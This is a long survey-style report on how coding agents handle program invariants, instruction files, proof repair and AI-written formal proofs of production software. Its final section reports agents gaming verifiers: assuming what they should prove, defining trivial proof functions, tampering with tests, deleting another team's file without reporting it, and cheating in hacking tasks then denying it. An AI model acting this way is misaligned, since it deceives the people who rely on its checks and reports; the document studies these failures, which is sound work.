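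Agents almost never repaired such failures, which they had not been asked to do, and only 1.9% of these attempts ended with all the tests passing. When the agent's own code had passed every earlier test, 56.6% of attempts were fully successful, about the same as the 54.3% for attempts that started from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' code is not itself harder to build on, and that the difficulty comes mainly from failures that carry over. This supports using executable invariants, which could have helped the next agent detect the existing failures.

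Other researchers have measured how long agent-written lines survive before someone modifies them. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show that the results can depend on the method. People appeared to modify code by the agent Devin sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the analysis allowed for similarities within a project. Survival is also a poor measure of whether code keeps its invariants, since a line that violates one may survive because nobody has noticed.

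### Edits that the task did not need

An agent can also break an invariant in code it had no reason to change. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in developers' own patches. Further checks showed that 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on similar inputs. A second measure, which also compared each block's effect on behaviour with the developers' patch, put agents 4.5 percentage points behind developers, but it favours developers because it uses their patch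 as the standard.

An unneeded edit may be a sensible safeguard, and the study does not count broken invariants. But most of these edits changed behaviour that the task's tests did not check, so a reviewer can't safely skip them.

Goel and colleagues also tried to remove unneeded code automatically, deleting a block whenever both the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests passed without it. More than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. Most of the wrongly deleted blocks implemented behaviour that neither set of tests exercised. This is good evidence that an agent can pass every test it can see and still lose behaviour that is needed.

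### When the requirements change

Before an agent can update an invariant, it has to work out which requirements still apply. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, tested this on five tasks from real open-source projects. One task concerns a function that looks up stored secrets. In the final version of the requirement, a missing secret causes an error if it is required and returns a default value if it is optional. The agent received the requirement in one of several forms:

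| Form | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Direct | The final requirement |
| Duplicate | The final requirement, then the same again |
| Split | The final requirement in parts, over several messages |
| Override | An older requirement, then the final one that replaces it |
| Cancellation | A temporary requirement, later withdrawn |

All five forms specify the same program. The agent always began from the same code after reading the whole history. Wu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and agent software, with three repeats.

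The average success rate was 78.8% for the direct form and 78.7% for the other four, but agents that succeeded with the direct form sometimes failed with another. This happened in 35 of the 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct form and had a valid result for every other form. In the secrets task, one agent kept the old behaviour for required secrets after reading the older requirement first.

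Chance may explain much of the effect in these 35 cases. Agents' results vary even when they repeat an identical task, and each case had four more chances to fail. The duplicate form also led to the most failures, 19, compared with 13 for cancellation, 11 for split and 8 for override, even though a repeated requirement leaves nothing to work out. Wu and colleagues do not attribute the effect to outdated requirements specifically. The study does show that an agent that succeeds once with a clear request may still fail after a longer discussion that reaches the same conclusion.

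They suggest that agents keep an explicit list of requirements, each marked as active, superseded or cancelled, but have not tested this. A project's list of invariants could serve the same purpose.

*MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks with several rounds of instructions, provides better evidence that agents have trouble when one rule replaces another. Agents followed new rules more often than rules that replaced earlier ones, probably because the earlier ones interfered. They also kept following rules in a project file more reliably over successive rounds than rules in the user's messages.

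Sometimes the task is to remove an invariant. In the case study *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent removed a central invariant from 189 files of a 717,000-line codebase. The project had no tests that could check the result, and no human reviewed the code, so the case is weak evidence of how reliably agents can do this.

### Rules in instruction files

Many projects keep instructions for coding agents in plain-text files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of every session. A file may describe the main folders, explain how to run the tests, and list rules such as "code in the core folder must not import code from the adapters folder".

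Unlike a program invariant, which restricts the state of a running program, an import rule of this kind restricts the source code. But every change has to preserve both, and a simple tool can check import rules. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, searched the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects and found 184 import rules they could check, in 115 of the projects.

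The code already broke at least 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One file bars the project's business code from using a standard JSON library, which that code imported 107 times. In another, the team says it is removing a user-interface library, and the number of forbidden imports later fell from 132 to 74. Such rules describe the code the team wants, but most files don't mark them as goals. By contrast, about 98% of the files' statements about where to find things were accurate.

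Ghimire and Damian confirmed only 14 new violations in 7,480 later commits (recorded changes) to code that the rules covered. Five came from the 1,728 commits that agents had helped with, and nine came from the 5,752 commits with no sign of an agent. The rate is higher for agents, but 14 violations are too few to establish a difference. They estimate that establishing one would take about 54,000 commits.

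### Whether agents obey the files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined whether coding agents follow instructions of all kinds. They had a language model turn each instruction into a script that checks whether a commit follows it, then ran the script on commits that agents had made under the file containing that instruction. Of 2,053 instructions, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Average compliance was 59.8% overall, but 38.2% for the 40 instructions about architecture, the category closest to system-wide invariants.

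These figures are rough. A quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit. In a manual check of 94 scripts, only 71% tested the instruction correctly, and a common fault was treating an example in the instruction file as a strict requirement. This fault may make reported compliance too low for some instructions, while for others it may be too high because many scripts count unrelated commits as compliant by default.

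The low score for architecture seems compatible with Ghimire and Damian's finding that new violations are rare, because an instruction to do something in a particular way is easier to fail than an import ban. Most commits have no reason to add a forbidden import, so an agent can obey the ban without ever considering it. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows about an invariant.

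Smaller studies suggest when compliance falls:

- *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that agents tend to comply less as they write more code within a session. The length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference.
- *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compared bans with requirements in long conversations. One model's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while it always included a required incident number. Many invariants are bans, such as "never let a balance go below zero".
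- *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so a rule may have no effect if the software does not load it automatically.
- *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that the wording of a rule affects how often agents comply.

A model also reads instructions from outside the instruction file. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) recorded the instructions that five coding tools add to a user's request, across 1,886 releases. The tools' makers sometimes rewrote large parts of these instructions, and only 48% of the changes the researchers traced came with a direct explanation. So an agent that obeys a project's rule under one release may not obey it under the next.

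### When the rule and the code disagree

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specifies one convention and the existing code uses another. In one project, the instructions are to report messages with the print command, but all the code uses a logging library. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) then had to add a feature.

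The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote the existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu report that *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) had found the same preference for the written rule in every trial. In one case, the code correctly used whole cents for amounts of money, but the rule specified floating-point numbers, which cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly.

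Xu and Wu attribute this to the software presenting the file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output to stop malicious text in a web page or file from taking control of the agent.

Adding one sentence to the user's instruction file raised the share of choices in which agents followed the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed. The sentence was an instruction to follow the code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report every inconsistency.

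This remedy suits the experiment, in which the file was always the outdated side, but it could be harmful for invariants. If the refund code already creates money, an agent that follows existing code over the file may copy the fault into the next feature. It might also keep adding imports that the team is trying to eliminate. Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as "run the tests before you commit", from descriptions, such as "we use print for progress messages", which anyone can check against the code. An invariant is a rule, so a project could mark its invariants as binding, list the known exceptions, and let the code override only the descriptions. The instruction to report conflicts is useful for both rules and descriptions, because a person can then decide whether the file or the code is wrong.

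Another approach is to update the descriptions and the code together. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a plain-language specification of a codebase and checks it by rebuilding the code from the specification alone. This can keep the specification consistent with the code, but the specification will include the code's bugs.

### Facts from different versions

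Agents seldom read a whole project. They query search tools, which keep an index of the functions and of which functions call which. After an edit, the index takes time to update. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of answer a tool can give in the meantime. An old answer is coherent because all its facts come from the previous version, while a mixed answer combines facts from two versions and so describes a program that never existed.

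Suppose the ledger switches from pounds to pence, and its rule changes from "the total is 150" to "the total is 15,000". The code satisfies the current rule before and after the switch. But an agent that receives the new rule with the old code will conclude that the balances are a hundred times too small, and may wrongly increase them.

Shi tested a simpler case, in which an edit renames a function and updates the code that calls it. The mixed answer showed the caller's new text but reported that it still called the old function. In 150 trials with various edits, a tool that combined the latest source text with an older index gave 2 faulty answers, both within a millisecond of the edit. The index updated in under a second, so an agent would rarely encounter this. Shi's own tool, which answers only from one complete version, gave no faulty answers in 150 trials. In a separate test of the renaming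 edit, two other tools each gave a mixed answer in all 30 trials. One of them does not refresh its index automatically in the setup Shi tested, so the mismatch lasts until someone refreshes the index.

Shi did not measure whether agents write worse code as a result. For invariants, mixed facts may mislead the agent, but the danger is limited if a verifier or test suite checks the actual files after the edit.

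### Repairing proofs

In the ledger, splitting the refund into two functions breaks the old proof because the total is temporarily wrong. The new proof has to describe the state between the two steps:

```
Before the refund:           shop + customer = 150
After debiting the shop:     shop + customer = 150 − r
After crediting the customer: shop + customer = 150
```

If another process can use the balances between the two steps, no proof can establish the original invariant. The programmer must either lock the accounts during a refund or change the invariant to include money in transit. A failed proof can therefore mean that the proof, the invariant or the code needs to change, and the verifier does not identify which.

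Researchers worked on proof repair before language models could do it. According to *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), a 2018 tool called PUMPKIN PATCH learned repairs from related changes to specifications and proofs, and a 2023 system called Baldur repaired whole proofs using error messages. The paper's own benchmark tests whether a proof needs repair after the program is rewritten. It leaves the Lean proof and its specification unchanged and checks whether the proof still passes.

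*VerusWeave* (2026) tests proof repair on concurrent Rust programs. The agent may change the proof but not the code or the specification. This rules out the easiest way to cheat, but it also prevents the benchmark from testing whether an agent recognises when the code or specification needs changing instead.

Silva and colleagues' results with missing lemmas suggest that an agent may also be able to replace a broken proof instead of repairing it. But their strongest agent failed mostly on the longest proofs, which people would least like to redo.

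A proof can also keep passing after its meaning has changed. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes this risk in a proof about a two-tank system, written in the proof assistant Isabelle. As the project added more general theory, a new layer could have changed the meaning of a requirement, or a result that depended on unproved conditions could have been given a name that suggested it had none. The project therefore adopted rules for the proof. For example, any public claim that the system meets all its requirements must list the assumptions that remain unproved. A successful build does not show whether a change preserves the original meaning, so someone has to compare the statements before and after the change.

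### What happens when an agent ignores a rule

The form of a rule determines what happens when an agent ignores it. Suppose an agent changes the ledger so that any refund above 50 takes the full amount from the shop but gives the customer 1 less. Or suppose it correctly adds deposits but doesn't update the rule that the total is 150.

| Form of the rule | Refunds above 50 lose money | Deposits are correct but the rule is out of date |
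|---|---|---|
| Prose in an instruction file | Nothing happens until someone notices the missing money | Nothing happens at first, but a later agent may follow the old rule and break deposits |
| Executable assertion | The program stops the first time a refund above 50 runs, in a test or in real use | The program stops at the first deposit |
| Proved invariant | The verifier rejects the change before the program runs | The verifier rejects the change until someone updates the rule and the proof |

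An invariant written in prose gives no warning in either case. An assertion does, but perhaps only months later, while a customer is using the program. A proof gives the earliest warning, but it also raises false alarms when a correct change breaks the old argument. These advantages also depend on how the project runs its checks. If nobody runs the verifier on a change, the proof applies only to an earlier version of the program and gives no more warning than prose. And if the agent can delete the assertion or weaken the proved statement, it can make the failure disappear without anyone being warned.

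Many prose rules could easily become executable checks. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that converts rules in instruction files this way. The code editor VS Code, for example, is built in layers, with general utilities in the lowest one. An agent asked for a function to tidy up file paths might put it near the code that needs it instead. ContextCov maps which parts of the program depend on which and reports any violation of the layers. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents complied with 88.3% of rules when ContextCov checked them, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Some rules depend on what a piece of code is for, which a dependency map can't show. ContextCov has a language model judge these and warns of possible violations.

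## Case reports of AI-written proofs for production software

A proof gives the earliest warning that a change has broken a rule, but few projects could ever spare the labor to write one. The proof of the operating-system core seL4 took 20 person-years, though *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 22. The paper also cites CompCert, a C compiler whose proofs took 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq, eight times the length of the compiler.

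In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A library is a collection of functions and can't run by itself, so someone has to write a *harness*, a small program that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the library. A harness for a compression library might look like this:

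```
read the input
packed = compress(input)
result = decompress(packed)
if result differs from input: abort
```

A fuzzer runs the harness on one input after another and reports any that make it crash or abort. Claude instead proved a statement about all inputs up to a certain size. In simplified form, it is:

```
For every input under 64 MB, the compiled harness exits normally,
without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
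```

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 harness entry points. Nobody had to write a separate specification for any of them. *Pre-QED* (2026) calls the method OSS-Verify and says its central premise is that the harness itself defines correct behaviour.

The proof covers far more inputs than fuzzing can. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Engineers can raise the 64 MB limit by regenerating the specification and repeating the proof.

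Such a proof still needs invariants, because the program contains loops. Suppose a library reads a number *n* from a file and then fills the first *n* places of a 16-byte buffer with zeros:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

To prove that no write lands outside the buffer, the model needs the invariant that i is never negative, which follows from the loop, and the fact that n is at most 16, which has to come from earlier code. If the program checks n before the loop, the proof succeeds. Otherwise no proof exists, and the failed attempt shows that a file in which n is 17 would break the program.

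The compiled version of this loop uses registers and memory addresses instead of the variables i and n, so the invariant must also specify which register holds the counter and where the buffer lies in memory. This makes the proofs very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof has 23 lines per line of C, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. Relative to the source code, Claude's proofs are therefore longer than seL4's, although they establish much less about what the software does.

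A reviewer has to read only the harness and the statement of the theorem, so the proof's length doesn't add to the reviewer's work. The reviewer still has to trust the proof checker and the model of the machine.

### Why the proofs concern compiled code

Claude's proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors with an open design. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verifying machine code removes the need to trust a compiler and saves work on formal models. A source-code verifier needs a separate model of every programming language, whereas programs in all languages compile to the same instructions, which are probably simpler to model.

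Another advantage is that the method works on existing software. By contrast, ten agents wrote the compression library lean-zip and its proofs from scratch in Lean, according to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*. Few projects would rewrite their code in a language designed for proofs, even if agents did the work.

The two routes also differ in what the proof covers. The lean-zip proofs did not cover Lean's runtime, which contained the memory fault. The binaries in the Anthropic project are statically linked, meaning that each file includes the supporting code the program needs, so a no-crash theorem about the binary has to cover that code too. If someone had compiled lean-zip this way with a harness that opens ZIP files, the no-crash theorem would have been false, and trying to prove it should have exposed the fault.

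However, most servers, laptops and phones do not use RISC-V, and a compiler may translate the same source code differently for their processors. A theorem about the RISC-V version does not automatically hold for the version that most people run. This limitation matters less for the bugs found during the proof work, since a check missing from the source code is usually missing on every processor.

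### Bugs found and patched on the way

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Others were logic errors. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

This is strong evidence that the proofs add something to testing, because the libraries were already part of a large fuzzing programme. It does not show that a proof is the most efficient way to find such bugs, since a model can also find many of them by reading the code. But once the last bug has been fixed, a proof rules out further crashes within its limits, which testing and code reading cannot do.

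Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem describes the patched version, so users benefit only if the maintainers accept the patch. The quality of the patch matters too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex vulnerabilities, varying the prompts and workflows. They counted a patch as successful if it closed every known way to exploit the vulnerability and made no erroneous change to the application's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate.

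A no-crash theorem protects against some of the failures that Mierczuk and colleagues describe. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths through the code. If the harness can reach a remaining path that leads to a crash, the proof will fail. The models also added fragile checks that passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. To satisfy the theorem, such a check would have to prevent a crash on every input under 64 MB, which is much harder to achieve by accident.

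But the theorem doesn't rule out unwanted changes in behaviour. Suppose an XML library overflows a buffer when a name is longer than 16 bytes. A patch that makes the library reject every document would prevent the overflow, and the no-crash theorem would hold. The ledger that refuses all payments satisfies its invariants in the same way. So maintainers still have to review each patch or test that it preserves the library's normal behaviour.

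### What the theorems leave out

The table shows the main limits of the guarantee.

| The theorem covers | It does not cover |
|---|---|
| The calls that the harness makes | Other functions, settings or sequences of calls |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| A single thread | Faults that depend on the timing of several threads |
| Code included in the binary | Code that the program loads while it runs |
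| A model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux | Real hardware or a real system that behaves differently |

The first limit is probably the most important for users of a library. A harness might call an XML parser once with its default settings, while a web browser calls it repeatedly with different ones. The theorem then doesn't cover the browser's use, even if every input is small. For this kind of reason, *Pre-QED* doubts that fuzz harnesses are a good basis for verification. Developers wrote the harnesses to find bugs quickly, not to represent every program that might use the library.

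A harness can also make the theorem weaker than it looks. Many fuzz tests ignore inputs that would take too long to process. If a harness exits immediately whenever the input is longer than 1,000 bytes, the theorem still holds for all inputs under 64 MB, but it is trivial for nearly all of them. Anyone relying on the result has to read the harness to rule this out, which takes much less time than reading the library because harnesses are short.

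Keles thinks the trusted base is still huge, and is especially concerned about the models of the processor and of a Linux process, which themselves need to be checked.

Keles also wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which property was proved and what it applies to. When people heard that seL4 was verified, they could assume the property was worth proving, because researchers had staked years of work and their reputations on it, and other experts had reviewed the result. An agent can now prove an unimportant property of any program in much less time, so the word "verified" alone carries less information. Keles credits Anthropic's announcement with stating its limits.

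### Beyond "does not crash"

"Does not crash" is an obvious requirement for almost any program. The 239 theorems are therefore excellent evidence that a model can find the intermediate invariants of a large proof, but weak evidence that it can choose what to prove. Some of the theorems establish more than the absence of crashes, because many harnesses contain assertions about the results, such as the comparison at the end of the compression example. When the harness includes that comparison, a proof that it never aborts also proves that decompression restores the original data.

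Anthropic went further in two smaller pieces of work. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines it. This is a much more specific property. For example, RFC 1950 requires the first two bytes of the data, read as one number, to be a multiple of 31, so that a program can detect a damaged header. A decompressor that ignored this rule would not conform, even if it never crashed.

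Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust, with a proof in Verus that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known edge cases. The two therefore differed on about 850 programs. If the proof showed agreement with the real CPython, there would be no differences, so it must be about a formal description of CPython that is inaccurate in places. The comparison was needed to check that description, and the high rate of agreement is good evidence that it is nearly right.

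The messaging app Signal is a case with more at stake. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. A program that sent every message unencrypted could satisfy a no-crash theorem but not this one. Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts it at about 6.5 million. The proof covers a harness for sessions and messages between two people, not all of Signal's library, so its limits are similar to those of the Anthropic project. However, the property it proves is much closer to what users care about.

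In these three cases, a good account of correct behaviour already existed in a public standard, a working interpreter or a published protocol. Most software has rules that no such source contains. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example of such a rule from a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. The rule is that any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fee when it runs.

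This rule is easy to break because the network accepts a transaction before running it. Suppose an account holds 10 coins and sends two transactions, each with a fee of 1. If the network accepts both, and the first transfers the remaining 9 coins to someone else, nothing is left to pay for the second. The design therefore makes accounts keep a reserve. But a user may want to empty an account, so the design allows an exception under certain conditions. The proof shows that the exception does not break the rule.

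That proof took 4 person-weeks in July 2025, when coding agents were much less useful for such work, and it concerns a model of the design. It is therefore mainly a second baseline for human effort, covering one invariant on a much smaller scale than seL4. Current agents could probably write such a proof faster, but people would still have to decide that every accepted transaction must be able to pay its fee, and when an account may be emptied. Tolmach and Klaus likewise argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification, building the model and choosing the assumptions.

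### An expert's account of working with an agent

Announcements of finished proofs include little about what went wrong along the way. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives more detail, although it dates from 2025 and concerns a research paper, not production software. An engineer at Galois, a formal methods company, used Claude Code to translate their own 2009 paper into Lean. The paper describes a logic for proving that a program's threads use only the permissions they have.

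Claude first wrote a plan, which the engineer then told it to carry out one stage at a time. Claude wrote each theorem with a placeholder for the proof and filled in the proof later. About halfway through the plan, it had produced 2,535 lines of Lean, almost none of them written by the engineer. The table shows how its attempts at individual tasks turned out.

| Outcome | How often |
|---|---|
| A large, complex task right at the first attempt | Rare |
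| Roughly right at first, then corrected in further rounds with the engineer | The typical case |
| Stuck on an error, trying similar fixes again and again | Fairly common |
| A simple mistake, often in syntax, that it could not fix | Fairly rare |
| A conceptual mistake that Lean accepted and the engineer missed | Rare, but very costly |

The last kind of mistake did the most harm because Claude wrote its misunderstanding into the comments and then relied on them in later work. Undoing this took so long that the engineer thinks the project took longer than it would have by hand. Claude became noticeably better at proving theorems when it had tools to query the state of an unfinished proof.

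The engineer trusts the theorems because Lean checked them, but is less confident in the formalisation as a whole. More than 60% of the code is definitions, and Lean cannot check whether they match the paper. An expert would have to audit all of them to be certain that they do.

The projects of October and November 2026 show that later language models are much better at writing proofs, so the delays are probably out of date. Better language models are less likely to fix the problem with definitions. The no-crash proofs partly avoid that problem by using one model of the machine for all 239 entry points, so a careful audit of that model benefits every proof. The definitions in the Galois project, by contrast, were used for only one paper.

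### Success rates and upkeep

Case reports can show that something is possible, roughly how much work it took, and how it can fail, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it will work on another project. A count of 123 proved libraries doesn't give a success rate, which also depends on how many libraries the researchers attempted and how they chose them. OSS-Fuzz libraries also suit the method unusually well because they already have harnesses and many do one well-defined job, such as reading a file format.

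In a study first released in November 2025, Tu and colleagues measured how often an agent called AutoRocq could prove individual lemmas from a fixed set of problems. At each point, AutoRocq decides whether to try the next proof step or first search Rocq's library for useful facts. For one lemma, which required showing that a variable equals 10, it searched for facts about absolute values. It tried 59 steps, 48 of which failed, and completed the proof in under three minutes.

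AutoRocq proved 48.0% of a set of mathematical lemmas but only 30.9% of a set of program lemmas, which tend to involve many more conditions at once. The best of the five older tools proved about 28% of the program lemmas. In a case study on memory-management code from the Linux kernel, AutoRocq proved 12 lemmas, while the older tools each proved between 2 and 10.

The success rate for single lemmas overstates how many whole programs an agent could verify, because a program is proved only when all its lemmas are. If a program needed three lemmas and the agent had an independent 30.9% chance of proving each, it would verify the program about 3% of the time. Compared with that, complete proofs for 239 compiled harnesses a year later are a very large advance. But the studies used different models, tools and properties, so they do not show how much of the advance came from better models.

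The reports also leave open whether anyone will keep the proofs up to date. Proofs about compiled code are especially likely to need updating, because a new version of the compiler can change the instructions even when the source code stays the same. *Pre-QED* lists several improvements that OSS-Verify would need before verification could become as routine as fuzzing, including using fewer tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) per proof and reusing proofs for components that several programs share. Without reuse, a change to one shared component could mean redoing the proof of every program that contains it.

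An agent might redo these proofs automatically whenever the code changes. In that case, a theorem could speed up development, as Lorica suggests in discussing lean-zip. The main theorem of lean-zip holds for every compression setting, so an agent could replace a slow routine with a faster one and keep the change only if it can still prove the theorem. However, the announcements from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are only weeks old, and it will take years of releases to find out how often such proofs break and how much work it takes to repair them.

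## Evidence on gamed specifications and on human review

A passing proof helps a reviewer only if the agent has not made the invariant meaningless and someone can judge whether it is the right invariant. Researchers have caught agents passing verification without doing the work, and have some counts of how often this happens. They know much less about how well people judge specifications.

### Passing without proving the point

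An agent can weaken the statement, as when the ledger's total changed from "150" to "at least 150". It can also leave the statement unchanged and assume what it should prove. Verification languages allow assumptions because a program may depend on hardware or outside libraries that nobody has verified. But *TLA-Verus* (2026) points out that when an agent puts such an assumption inside a proof, the verifier Verus still reports no errors.

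*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern of cheating in AI-written Rust proofs, in which the model tells the verifier to assume something instead of proving it. In one example, a model had to prove that a function correctly reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model wrote the loop and then, in place of a proof, told the verifier to assume that every number was below the threshold.

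Such gaps are harder to see in a large project. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an effort to translate a long mathematical proof into Lean. Its log for April 2026 records a result that depended on an omitted proof and, eleven days later, a result whose hypotheses assumed its conclusion. The equivalent for the ledger would be "if refunds preserve the total, then refunds preserve the total". Lean accepts the proof of such a statement as complete, so a search for unproved steps doesn't reveal the problem.

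*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) counted the shortcuts agents took when asked to prove 2,705 specifications across 43 Lean projects based on real software. Agents had 90 minutes per project to prove the specifications, either for existing code or for code they wrote themselves. The grader listed every axiom each proof depended on and accepted only Lean's three standard axioms and any that the project's curators had approved. It rejected 368 results for depending on other axioms. The strongest agent was GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort. The grader classed 14% of that agent's failures as cheating, or about 2% of all the specifications it was given.

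Most of these rejections are weak evidence of dishonesty. The usual cause was a standard Lean command that has the compiler test a claim for every possible case, without the kernel checking a proof. In a project on Base58, a way of writing data with 58 symbols, GPT-5.5 used the command to show that converting each number from 0 to 57 into its symbol and back gives the original number. The claim is true and the command is legitimate, but using it means trusting the whole compiler. In that run, 28 of the 53 specifications failed for this reason.

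Another shortcut was much harder to detect. While Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark, an agent had to write a program that finds shortest paths and prove that its answers are optimal. The agent supplied two versions of the function. The one used in the proof was defined as whatever answer the specification calls optimal, which made the proof trivial. A separate, ordinary algorithm did the computing, and it agreed with the reference program on all 20,440 graphs tested, so the program may well have been correct. But the proof did not cover that algorithm, so someone could later have introduced a bug into it without breaking the proof.

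Ye and colleagues note that a stronger specification would not have helped. If a specification picks out a single best answer, the version in the proof satisfies it by definition. They instead changed the grader to reject any submission that separates the two versions in this way.

Sometimes the proof checker itself has a bug. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a bug in Lean before version 4.20.0 let one command report success without producing a properly checked theorem. At least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug.

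### How much cheating varies between models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

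The table combines rates from Gray Swan with rates reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
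| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates differ by a factor of almost 80, and Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A team therefore can't rely on a general figure for "AI agents", or even on one for a single developer's models. These scenarios are ordinary agent tasks and do not measure how often a model weakens a specification. A model that rarely deletes other people's files might still add an assumption to a difficult proof, and nobody has shown that the two rates are correlated.

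### Mistakes and strategies

A flawed specification rarely shows why it is flawed. The model may have misread the requirement, left in a placeholder, or chosen the flaw because the check would accept it. Models and people often write unfaithful specifications by accident, so a weak postcondition alone is poor evidence that the model gamed the check deliberately.

Training can also produce shortcuts that the model didn't plan. If an empty specification that passes the verifier scores higher than a serious attempt that fails, as Huang and colleagues warn, a model will learn to write more empty ones, whether or not it represents them as cheating.

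*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that training can encourage. A model may tamper with the check, for example by overwriting tests or deleting assertions, or it may leave the check intact and produce an answer that passes without the intended reasoning.

The clearest signs of strategy come from hacking exercises, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on such tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts. Some models looked up published solutions. When the instructions banned this, cheating became less common, but more of it took the form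 of probing the test infrastructure, a shift that is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

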